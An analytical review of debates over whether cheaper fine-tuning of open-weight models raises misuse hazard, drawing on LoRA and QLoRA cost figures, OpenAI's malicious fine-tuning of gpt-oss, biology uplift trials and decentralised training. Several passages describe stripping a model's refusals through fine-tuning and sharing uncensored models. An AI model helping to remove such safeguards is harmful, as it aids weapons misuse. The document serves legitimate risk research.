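# Cheaper fine-tuning of open-weight AI models: the 2023 hazard argument and the marginal-risk objection

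## The two papers, their terms, and how fine-tuning became cheaper

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can monitor use and cut it off.

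Two papers from the winter of 2023–24 disagree about how to judge the dangers of open-weight models. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued that these models become more hazardous as fine-tuning gets cheaper and easier to share. Fine-tuning is further training that changes what a finished model does. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that anyone assessing an open-weight model should ask how much risk it adds beyond what would exist without it.

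Alan Chan, Ben Bucknall, Herbie Bradley and David Krueger presented the first paper in December 2023 at SoLaR, a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The short conceptual paper, which has no experiments, surveys techniques that make fine-tuning more accessible and considers who would use them and for what, with chemical weapons as the running example. The second paper, by Kapoor and 24 colleagues, is dated 27 February 2024. It is a position paper centred on a six-step framework for checking claims about misuse. Its authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, and a few worked for organisations that release open models, such as Meta and EleutherAI. In a post about the paper, Kapoor and colleagues noted that a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, was then preparing a report on open models. They published the final version at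 the International Conference on Machine Learning later in 2024.

Chan and colleagues stated their conclusion at two strengths. In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, they wrote that more accessible fine-tuning "will likely increase hazard", partly by "diffusing responsibility for harms", and that they had not evaluated the benefits. In the full paper's abstract, they wrote "may" instead of "will likely", cited the difficulty of oversight instead of diffused responsibility, and said they would discuss the benefits. The full paper's introduction still has "will likely". It seems fairer to hold them to the weaker wording. They ended by listing the supply of fine-tuning data and the balance between attack and defence as uncertainties, and they acknowledged that the hazards had "not yet materialized".

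### What access to weights changes

Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage of training. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of pretraining the Llama 2 models at about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs) at a rental price of $1.80 an hour. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and adjusts them with a much smaller set of examples. Chan and colleagues estimate that it takes orders of magnitude less computing power, data and expertise. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the trainer gives the model sample prompts with the desired answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the model learns from people's ratings of its answers, involves more stages and costlier data, so Chan and colleagues expected people with few resources to stick to supervised fine-tuning.

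A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), including Chan and Bucknall, wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that release has no "undo" function. If the developer later finds a flaw and issues a corrected version, users don't have to switch to it, and a malicious user has good reason not to. Kapoor and colleagues agreed, listing the inability to rescind access among five properties that set open models apart. They added that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing the weights but cannot reach the copies already made.

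Closed models allow some fine-tuning too, and in an appendix Chan and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning downloaded weights. In 2023, an OpenAI customer could upload examples and have the company fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for $0.80 per 100,000 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. This was cheap, and easier for a beginner than handling weights. But the customer did not learn which training method the company used, could not change it, and might lose the result when the company retired the underlying model. The company could also inspect the training data and refuse the job, which nobody can do when people fine-tune downloaded weights on their own machines. Both papers cited evidence that users can get around the safeguards of such services, so keeping a model closed gives its developer the opportunity to exercise control but no assurance that the control will work.

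Chan and colleagues were also specific about what they meant by hazard. They took over a formula from Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. Exposure is how much people come into contact with those sources, and vulnerability is how badly the contact harms them. In email fraud, hazard would include the number and skill of the fraudsters, exposure the number of people who receive their messages, and vulnerability how readily those people hand over money. Chan and colleagues argued only about hazard and left the other two factors to later work. Because the factors multiply, a rise in hazard raises risk only if the others do not fall enough to cancel it. For example, if hazard grew by half while vulnerability shrank by a third, risk would stay the same. Their conclusion, even if correct, is therefore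 not enough on its own to judge risk.

### Cost reduction

Chan and colleagues use "cost reduction" to mean any advance that lowers the computing cost of fine-tuning a model to a given capability. Some savings come from better algorithms. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps extra running averages for every weight it trains. Plain stochastic gradient descent keeps none, which frees memory but makes training brittle and its settings laborious to tune. Zeroth-order methods avoid backpropagation, the memory-intensive step that calculates how each weight should change. Offloading moves the model into a computer's ordinary, cheaper memory, from which the GPU fetches one layer at a time, though the total memory requirement stays the same.

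Synthetic data lowers the cost of training examples because a small model can learn from answers that a larger model has generated, so nobody has to pay people to write them. Researchers in 2023 disagreed about what the small model gains. Some reported drastic improvement, while others found that it picked up the larger model's style but little of its accuracy. Chan and colleagues said only that it was plausible the method would improve.

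The most striking figures in their survey concern two other techniques: training fewer numbers, and storing numbers less precisely. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the model's input. Full fine-tuning changes every number in every grid. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and learned a correction to it, built as the product of two thin matrices:

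W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 numbers each, so the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full matrix holds. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first. After training, one can add BA to W₀ permanently, or keep B and A in a small separate file and swap it for another when the task changes. The method rests on the hypothesis that adapting even a complex model requires only a simple change to its weights. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in matrices whose full rank is 12,288.

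On GPT-3 they cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000, the "four orders of magnitude" that Chan and colleagues reported. At rank 4, the arithmetic above gives a factor of 1,536 for each of GPT-3's larger matrices. The rest of the saving came from leaving most of the matrices unchanged. The file that records the fine-tuning shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training fell much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the whole frozen model still has to stay in memory.

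In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reduced that remainder through quantization, which means storing numbers at lower precision. A weight normally takes up 16 bits. They stored each frozen weight in 4 bits, enough for 16 distinct values, which they spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights tend to follow. Each block of 64 weights shares a scaling factor. The software expands the stored weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, and training changes only the small LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, roughly the 15-fold reduction that Chan and colleagues cited, so the job fitted on a single professional GPU. After 24 hours of training on one such GPU, the team's chatbot reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on a benchmark of the time.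 They warned in the same paper that chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy, so the score is better evidence of how little computing the training needed than of how good the chatbot was.

Training 10,000 times fewer weights also makes fine-tuning far less than 10,000 times cheaper. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the calculation. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to produce the output, N² to pass the error signal backwards and N² to work out the change to the matrix, or 3N² in total. LoRA avoids the last N² but adds 6Nr for its two thin matrices. With N at 4,096 and r at 8, LoRA needs 67 percent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Memory use falls much more, which reduces the number of GPUs someone needs at once. These techniques did more to increase the number of people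 who can fine-tune a large model than to reduce the computation in each job.

In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on datasets too large for its thin matrices to absorb. It is therefore weakest at teaching a model a large body of new material. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The hardware for reinforcement learning is thus less of a barrier to people with few resources than was expected in 2023, although they still need a reliable way to score the model's answers. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, even when the resulting models score equally well.

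By late 2026 anyone could buy LoRA training for some of the largest open-weight models by the token. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to all customers in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. In November 2026 Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed training on Kimi K2.6, a successor of the same size, at $4.84 per million tokens. OpenAI's 2023 price for training GPT-3.5 Turbo works out at $8 per million. One pass over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $48 on Kimi K2.6 and $320 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Prices vary between sellers, and Together AI's *Pricing* for the same month listed Kimi K2.6 at $15 per million tokens, or $150 for the same job.

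The list by Chan and colleagues doesn't fully explain these prices. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and Thinking Machines charges by the number of weights used. The training runs on the seller's machines, so the seller could in principle look at the data, as OpenAI could in 2023. Someone who wants more privacy can rent the hardware alone. Together AI charged $3.99 an hour for an H100, a GPU with more memory than Dettmers and colleagues needed, so a 24-hour run like theirs would cost about $96.

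### Cost sharing

Chan and colleagues used the term cost sharing for advances that let many parties split the cost of fine-tuning. One such advance is decentralised training, which spreads a single training job over machines in different places. Large training runs normally take place in one data centre because the GPUs have to exchange a lot of data over very fast links. Decentralised training copes with slower links by scheduling the work so that machines wait for each other less, or by compressing what they send. Chan and colleagues took their main figure from *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2022), which found that training on a network 100 times slower than a state-of-the-art data centre's took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. The team simulated a worldwide spread of machines using measurements of real networks.

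Sharing of this sort can raise the total cost and still lower what each participant pays. If a job costs 3.5 times as much and 100 people split it equally, each pays 3.5 percent of the original price. Each participant saves money once the number of participants exceeds the factor by which the cost has grown.

People can also divide the work by skill. One group fine-tunes a model on a language, another fine-tunes a copy on a task, and someone combines the two into a model that performs the task in that language. Chan and colleagues cited two experiments of this kind. Neither group needs examples of the task in that language, and such examples may not exist. LoRA files are small, which makes sharing this work even easier. But Chan and colleagues thought it highly speculative that people could merge expert models in fields like programming and biology into one broadly capable system.

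Large companies benefit from the same advances, so they might keep any lead they have. Chan and colleagues replied that a company runs short of staff and attention before it runs out of possible projects. OpenAI had about 375 employees in 2023, far fewer people than the open-source community could draw on. The reply is a persuasive reason to expect many varied fine-tuned models from outsiders, but it does little to show that any of them will rival the companies' best.

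### Benefits

Chan and colleagues acknowledged three benefits of cheaper fine-tuning. First, it lets academics and independent researchers study how models work and how to make them safer. Their example was the "reversal curse": a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. Researchers could establish this only by fine-tuning models themselves. Second, it lets communities adapt models to minority languages that no central developer would consider worth supporting. Third, it may keep the power to shape AI from concentrating in a few corporations and states, for instance by letting civil society groups build their own tools for checking the media.

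The research benefit has the best evidence behind it. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined about 550 papers that mentioned well-known open models and found 258 that needed access to weights. With closed models, researchers did almost nothing except enter prompts and study the answers. Most of the open models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights, small enough for one GPU or a small cluster, so affordability very likely mattered along with openness. The count shows that researchers depend on open weights, but it does not measure the value of their findings.

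Chan and colleagues supported the claim about power with an argument but no data. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argued that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave and let more firms compete in building products on it. But they also argued that open models are unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply the chips and computing power that everyone who fine-tunes a model still depends on.

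## The argument that cheaper fine-tuning helps attackers more than defenders

Chan and colleagues set these benefits against the danger of deliberate misuse. Their example is a small group, unconnected to any state, that wants to carry out an attack with chemical weapons. They gave a short version of the argument in the body of the paper and a fuller one in an appendix. It has five steps:

1. Some small non-state groups already want to carry out such attacks.
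2. What a group hopes to gain from an attack depends on its motives, which cheaper fine-tuning does not change.
3. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers the cost of an attack, because more groups can afford to build a model that coaches them through the work.
4. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps states to deter these groups, but by less. States mainly lack the sensors to trace an attack and the jurisdiction to punish it, and a better model supplies neither.
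5. On balance, attacks become more worthwhile, so more groups will attempt them.

Chan and colleagues claimed that more motivated groups would attack, not that all of them would. Treating the gain from an attack as fixed is a simplification, because a model that made success more likely would also raise the gain a group could expect. But a higher expected gain, like lower costs, would lead more groups to attack, so the simplification does not weaken the argument.

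### A worked example

Chan and colleagues illustrated their conclusion with two bell curves, one slightly to the right of the other, but gave no numbers. Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a group's net benefit from an attack, meaning its expected gain minus the attack's cost, is normally distributed across groups with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. A group attacks only if its net benefit is above zero, which is three standard deviations above the mean, so about 135 in 100,000 groups attack.

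Now suppose that cheaper fine-tuning lowers each group's costs by 0.7 units but lets states raise them by 0.2. The whole curve moves right by the difference, 0.5. The share above zero rises to 0.621 percent, which is 4.6 times as many attackers as before.

A modest shift has a large effect here because so few groups started near the threshold. If the mean were −2, the same shift would multiply the share by only 2.9, from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. The real increase would depend on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where few cases can be observed, so the example illustrates the argument but does not estimate the size of the increase.

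Chan and colleagues conceded that more attacks need not mean more harm, because defences may improve too. If the number of attacks rose to 4.6 times its original level but better defences cut the harm from each attack to a fifth, total harm would fall by 8 percent. If defences cut it only to a quarter, total harm would rise by 15 percent.

### What attackers lack

Cheaper fine-tuning helps a group only if cost was holding it back. Chan and colleagues accepted that many groups would lack expertise instead. They thought writing the training code would be a minor obstacle, given the number of tutorials and free tools, but were much less sure that getting training data would be. Removing a model's safeguards seemed to them extremely cheap and needed no data that was hard to find, but they acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" about whether small groups could add a capability that the model lacked.

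Proponents of the 2023 hazard argument had some reasons to think a language model could help attackers. Part of the relevant knowledge is public, and a model can explain research papers that a layperson could not follow. Asking a model also avoids the risk that the police will discover a group while it looks for a human expert. Even a model that fills small gaps could matter, because minor omissions can make an attack fail. Against these reasons, proponents weighed tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. Knowledge that isn't on the internet is hard to put in a training set.

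Chan and colleagues also cited a broader objection from Montague's *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023). As they describe it, the bottleneck for biological attacks is testing whether an agent can spread, which seems to be orders of magnitude harder than making it. If so, a model that helped only with production would leave most of the work undone. The objection applies most strongly to new agents meant to cause epidemics. It is weaker for known pathogens, and it has little force against Chan and colleagues' main example, a chemical weapon, because chemical weapons do not spread from person to person.

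Chan and colleagues' largest concession was that the models of the time "do not seem to be helpful" for their example and that the argument applied better to the next generation. They were more confident in the appendix, where they described models equipped with software tools as already somewhat capable in chemical and biological synthesis. The two statements are compatible if "somewhat capable" means too weak to be of practical use. Either way, the argument was mostly a forecast, which can be tested against models released since then.

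### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an adversary who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. This adversary is far more capable than the small groups in Chan and colleagues' argument.

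The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology questions, and trained another on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, in which contestants exploit deliberately flawed software to find hidden text.

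For comparison, Wallace and colleagues ran three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of capability, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did as follows on OpenAI's four biology tests:

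| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |

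On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20 percent on the long answers but scored below a strong expert's 54 percent on finding errors in protocols.

Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance very little. The improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches too early, which extra training in hacking did not fix. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters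 of the professional set. Needing that many attempts might deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Scarce training data may be less of an obstacle than Chan and colleagues thought, because a strong model already contains much of the knowledge and fine-tuning only has to remove the refusals. But the same finding weakens the link between the price of fine-tuning and the hazard. Removing refusals was already extremely cheap in 2023, so a further drop in price changes little for an attacker, and the downloaded model's capabilities before fine-tuning matter more.

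Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They named several reasons for caution. Their specialist datasets were small and their software tools simple, so someone else might get more out of the model. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and all the biology tests measured answers to questions, not laboratory work.

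### Trials with people

By early 2025, models were answering such questions better than most specialists. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) noted that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices can use some of this ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based trial, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The trial's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold.

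The best evidence about physical work is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use language models. That half had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

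Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), so the trial found no benefit on its main outcome. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on average through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

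The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out parts of a real project that would make an attacker's work harder, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models were closed, and nobody had fine-tuned them for the tasks, but with the classifiers off they are still a reasonable stand-in for the best help an attacker could have got in mid-2025 from an open-weight model without refusals.

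*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' records, casts doubt on the idea that poor manual skill explains the result. It looked at one task that began with a planning problem people could solve at a computer alone. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting past the choice of materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models that the researchers tested no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 41 percent may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who planned well may also have been better at the bench. But a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger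 benefit.

Some kinds of tacit knowledge give more protection than others. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio's scientists estimated that novices can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argued that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Automation may also lower the barrier. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discussed a Chinese laboratory where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments, but noted that the work did not show that novices could use it for anything dangerous.

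The danger would grow more slowly than novices' skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a five-fold benefit. A five-fold benefit is well above the range Hong and colleagues considered plausible for mid-2025 models.

### Defence beyond deterrence

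Chan and colleagues argued that cheaper fine-tuning helps states less than attackers. To deter attacks, a state must be able to find out who was responsible and punish them. Chan and colleagues argued that states struggle with attribution because they lack sensors in the right places, not because they cannot analyse the data. Where analysis is the problem, a state can already afford to build a model for it. Punishment often fails because the perpetrators are in another country, outside the courts' jurisdiction, and cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change that.

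This is a good case that cheaper fine-tuning does little for deterrence, but deterrence is only one kind of defence. Vaccines and medicines reduce the harm from an attack whether or not anyone identifies the attacker, and Chan and colleagues recommended work on broad-spectrum antivirals elsewhere in the paper. This matters especially in cybersecurity, where the main defenders are the companies that write and run software. They can use a model to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, without needing sensors or jurisdiction.

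Attackers may still have the advantage in cybersecurity. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, pointed out that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang also cited early polling in which experts leaned towards a short-term advantage for attackers. This argument differs from the one about sensors and borders, though, and would need its own evidence.

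Chan and colleagues discounted the benefit to states because computing cost is not what limits them, but did not fully address whether the same reasoning applies to attackers. If know-how limits attackers more than computing cost does, the benefit to attackers deserves a similar discount. The curve in the worked example would still move to the right if attackers gained slightly more than states, but perhaps not very far.

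### Whether the capability would spread anyway

Chan and colleagues considered the objection that dangerous capabilities will become widely available whatever happens to fine-tuning. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Once small groups can afford to pretrain a capable model, they will not need to download and fine-tune someone else's.

They replied that this would take a long time. In computer vision, researchers had found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every nine months. Chan and colleagues applied this rate to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with a reported training cost of $100 million, and asked when the cost would fall to $1,000. With t in months:

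$100,000,000 × 0.5^(t/9) = $1,000

The cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 halvings. At nine months per halving, that would take about 12.5 years, until the mid-2030s. Chan and colleagues thought society could use the time to build defences and strengthen liability rules.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed halving time and budget. If the cost halved every four months, the wait would shrink to about 5.5 years. The nine-month figure comes from image recognition, not language models. It also covers only improvements in algorithms, so cheaper hardware would shorten the wait further. A group with $1 million to spend instead of $1,000, at the low end of the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined, would wait only five years at the nine-month rate, although it would still need the data and expertise for pretraining.

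Falling prices for using AI models do not settle this question, because they reflect the cost of running a model that is already trained. The cost of training the newest models does not settle it either, because that cost can rise while the cost of matching an older model falls. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay on the future of open releases, describes large language models as extremely expensive to train and becoming more so.

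Developers gave away the results of expensive pretraining, so attackers did not have to wait for pretraining to become cheap. Zhang reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. Anyone could therefore download a model well beyond GPT-4 less than three years after GPT-4 came out. Zhang also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In July 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If the estimate holds for biology, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026.

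The objection was right that the capability would spread, but it spread through downloaded weights rather than through groups pretraining their own models. A group that pretrains its own model doesn't need anyone else's weights, but one that downloads a model usually has safeguards to remove, so fine-tuning stayed relevant. The length of the window therefore also depends on what a few developers decide to publish. *Open Weight Durability* attributes today's releases to overinvestment, prestige, light regulation and the wish to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicts that a Chinese company that took the lead would not release its weights. In that case the gap between open and closed models could widen again, and the cost of pretraining would again determine how fast the capability spreads.

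Governments could also act to widen it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that they would do so soon after a first serious incident. It reasons that most bioterrorists fail, and that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt a ban. The post acknowledges the main weakness of this view, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that no one may attempt an attack between those two stages. A ban would also leave attackers with the models they had already downloaded.

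## Oversight of many modified models, and safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Unlike the misuse argument, a second argument by Chan and colleagues does not depend on people who set out to do harm. They argued that sharing costs lets scattered groups build capable models together, by pooling their computers or combining models they have fine-tuned separately. Many of these groups would have legitimate reasons, such as wanting a model suited to their own work or one to give away. Chan and colleagues claimed that some of the resulting models would be general enough, or would have taken enough computation to train, that someone ought to test them for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims that the builders did not intend. They did not claim that these models would be much better than the leading companies' models.

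Chan and colleagues accepted that hazard would not rise if someone could test all these models reliably. But tests miss things, and good ones are expensive because a developer may have to hire specialists in many fields to probe a model over a long period. A large company can pay for that, but a regulator would struggle to impose the cost on a loose group whose members may be anonymous. A dedicated organisation could do the testing instead, but it might not keep up with the number of models, and automated testing was still at an early stage in 2023. Some dangerous models would therefore go untested, and harm could follow if someone misused one or used a misaligned one in good faith.

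A hypothetical example shows why the number of models matters. Suppose testers can examine 40 models a year, one model in 20 has a serious flaw, and tests miss a fifth of the flaws. If only 40 models need testing, on average two are flawed and 0.4 go undetected. If 400 need testing and capacity stays the same, 20 are flawed and 18.4 go undetected. Ten times as many models produce 46 times as many undetected flaws. The calculation assumes that testers pick models at random and that the additional models are as likely to be dangerous as the first 40, which may well be false.

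A developer with good intentions can also make a model less safe without noticing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite research in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behavior in relatively safe models. They add that many developers often modify an open-weight model in turn, so one of them can introduce a hidden fault that later developers inherit.

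### Pooled training in 2025 and 2026

Chan and colleagues thought pooled computers might one day provide more computing power than the largest AI companies have. Slow connections are the main technical obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years without special techniques. Compression removes much of the delay, and some developers also let each machine train alone for many steps before it exchanges results. By the end of 2025 they had trained models of up to 40 billion weights this way, but with about a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of the time.

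Two runs reported in 2026 went further, in different ways. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained by participants who could join and leave without anyone's approval. *Agora*, from the company Pluralis Research (2026), describes a much smaller model that 330 contributors trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. The table compares them with an older pooled run and with Meta's Llama 2, estimating computation by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

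| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight high-end GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable GPU |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only |

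Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6. By March 2026, pooled training had produced a model roughly as good as one Meta released for free in July 2023. Few people could take part. *Orion-100B*, a post by the rival company Macrocosmos AI, puts the cost of the required hardware at about $50 an hour per participant. The Pluralis run was far easier to join and 63 percent as efficient as training in a data centre. If its contributors had split the work equally, each would have supplied about half a percent of the computation that a data-centre run needs.

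Pooled training runs are still much smaller than the largest runs overall, but they are growing faster. Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about five-fold for the largest runs overall. At those rates, pooled runs would catch up after five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that pooled projects could gather enough machines to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied enough computation in 100 days to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

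The prediction about oversight has held up better than the one about scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are easy to detect and have few owners, which gives governments something to regulate, while a community that trains over the internet has no central point of control. The software behind Covenant-72B checked whether each contribution improved the model. This protects the training run from saboteurs and freeloaders but does not test whether the finished model is safe.

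A group can also skip pretraining and pool its computers to fine-tune an existing model. The INTELLECT-2 project used reinforcement learning across more than 800 machines to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections because most of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do alone.

### Modified versions and missing tests

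Most of the growth in the number of models has probably come from cheaper fine-tuning rather than shared pretraining costs. One person can download a strong model, fine-tune it for tens of dollars and upload the result. The downloaded model is also much better than any that pooled pretraining has produced. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

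Counts of modified models are rough. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found a growing number of models altered to get around safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of text models have been fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and say the site may receive thousands of new models of all kinds each day. Many of these may be near-copies, so the number of distinct models that need testing is surely smaller. Even so, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

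Even the original models get little of the testing that open release calls for. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and looked at 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

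Chan and colleagues expected models to go untested because the builders would be scattered, short of money or anonymous. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, most of them from large companies such as Alibaba, Google and Microsoft. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after deliberate tampering. This finding supports Chan and colleagues' conclusion, but only part of their explanation. These companies are easy to find and can afford the tests, which nobody required them to run. A shortage of testers for small projects therefore doesn't explain the gap.

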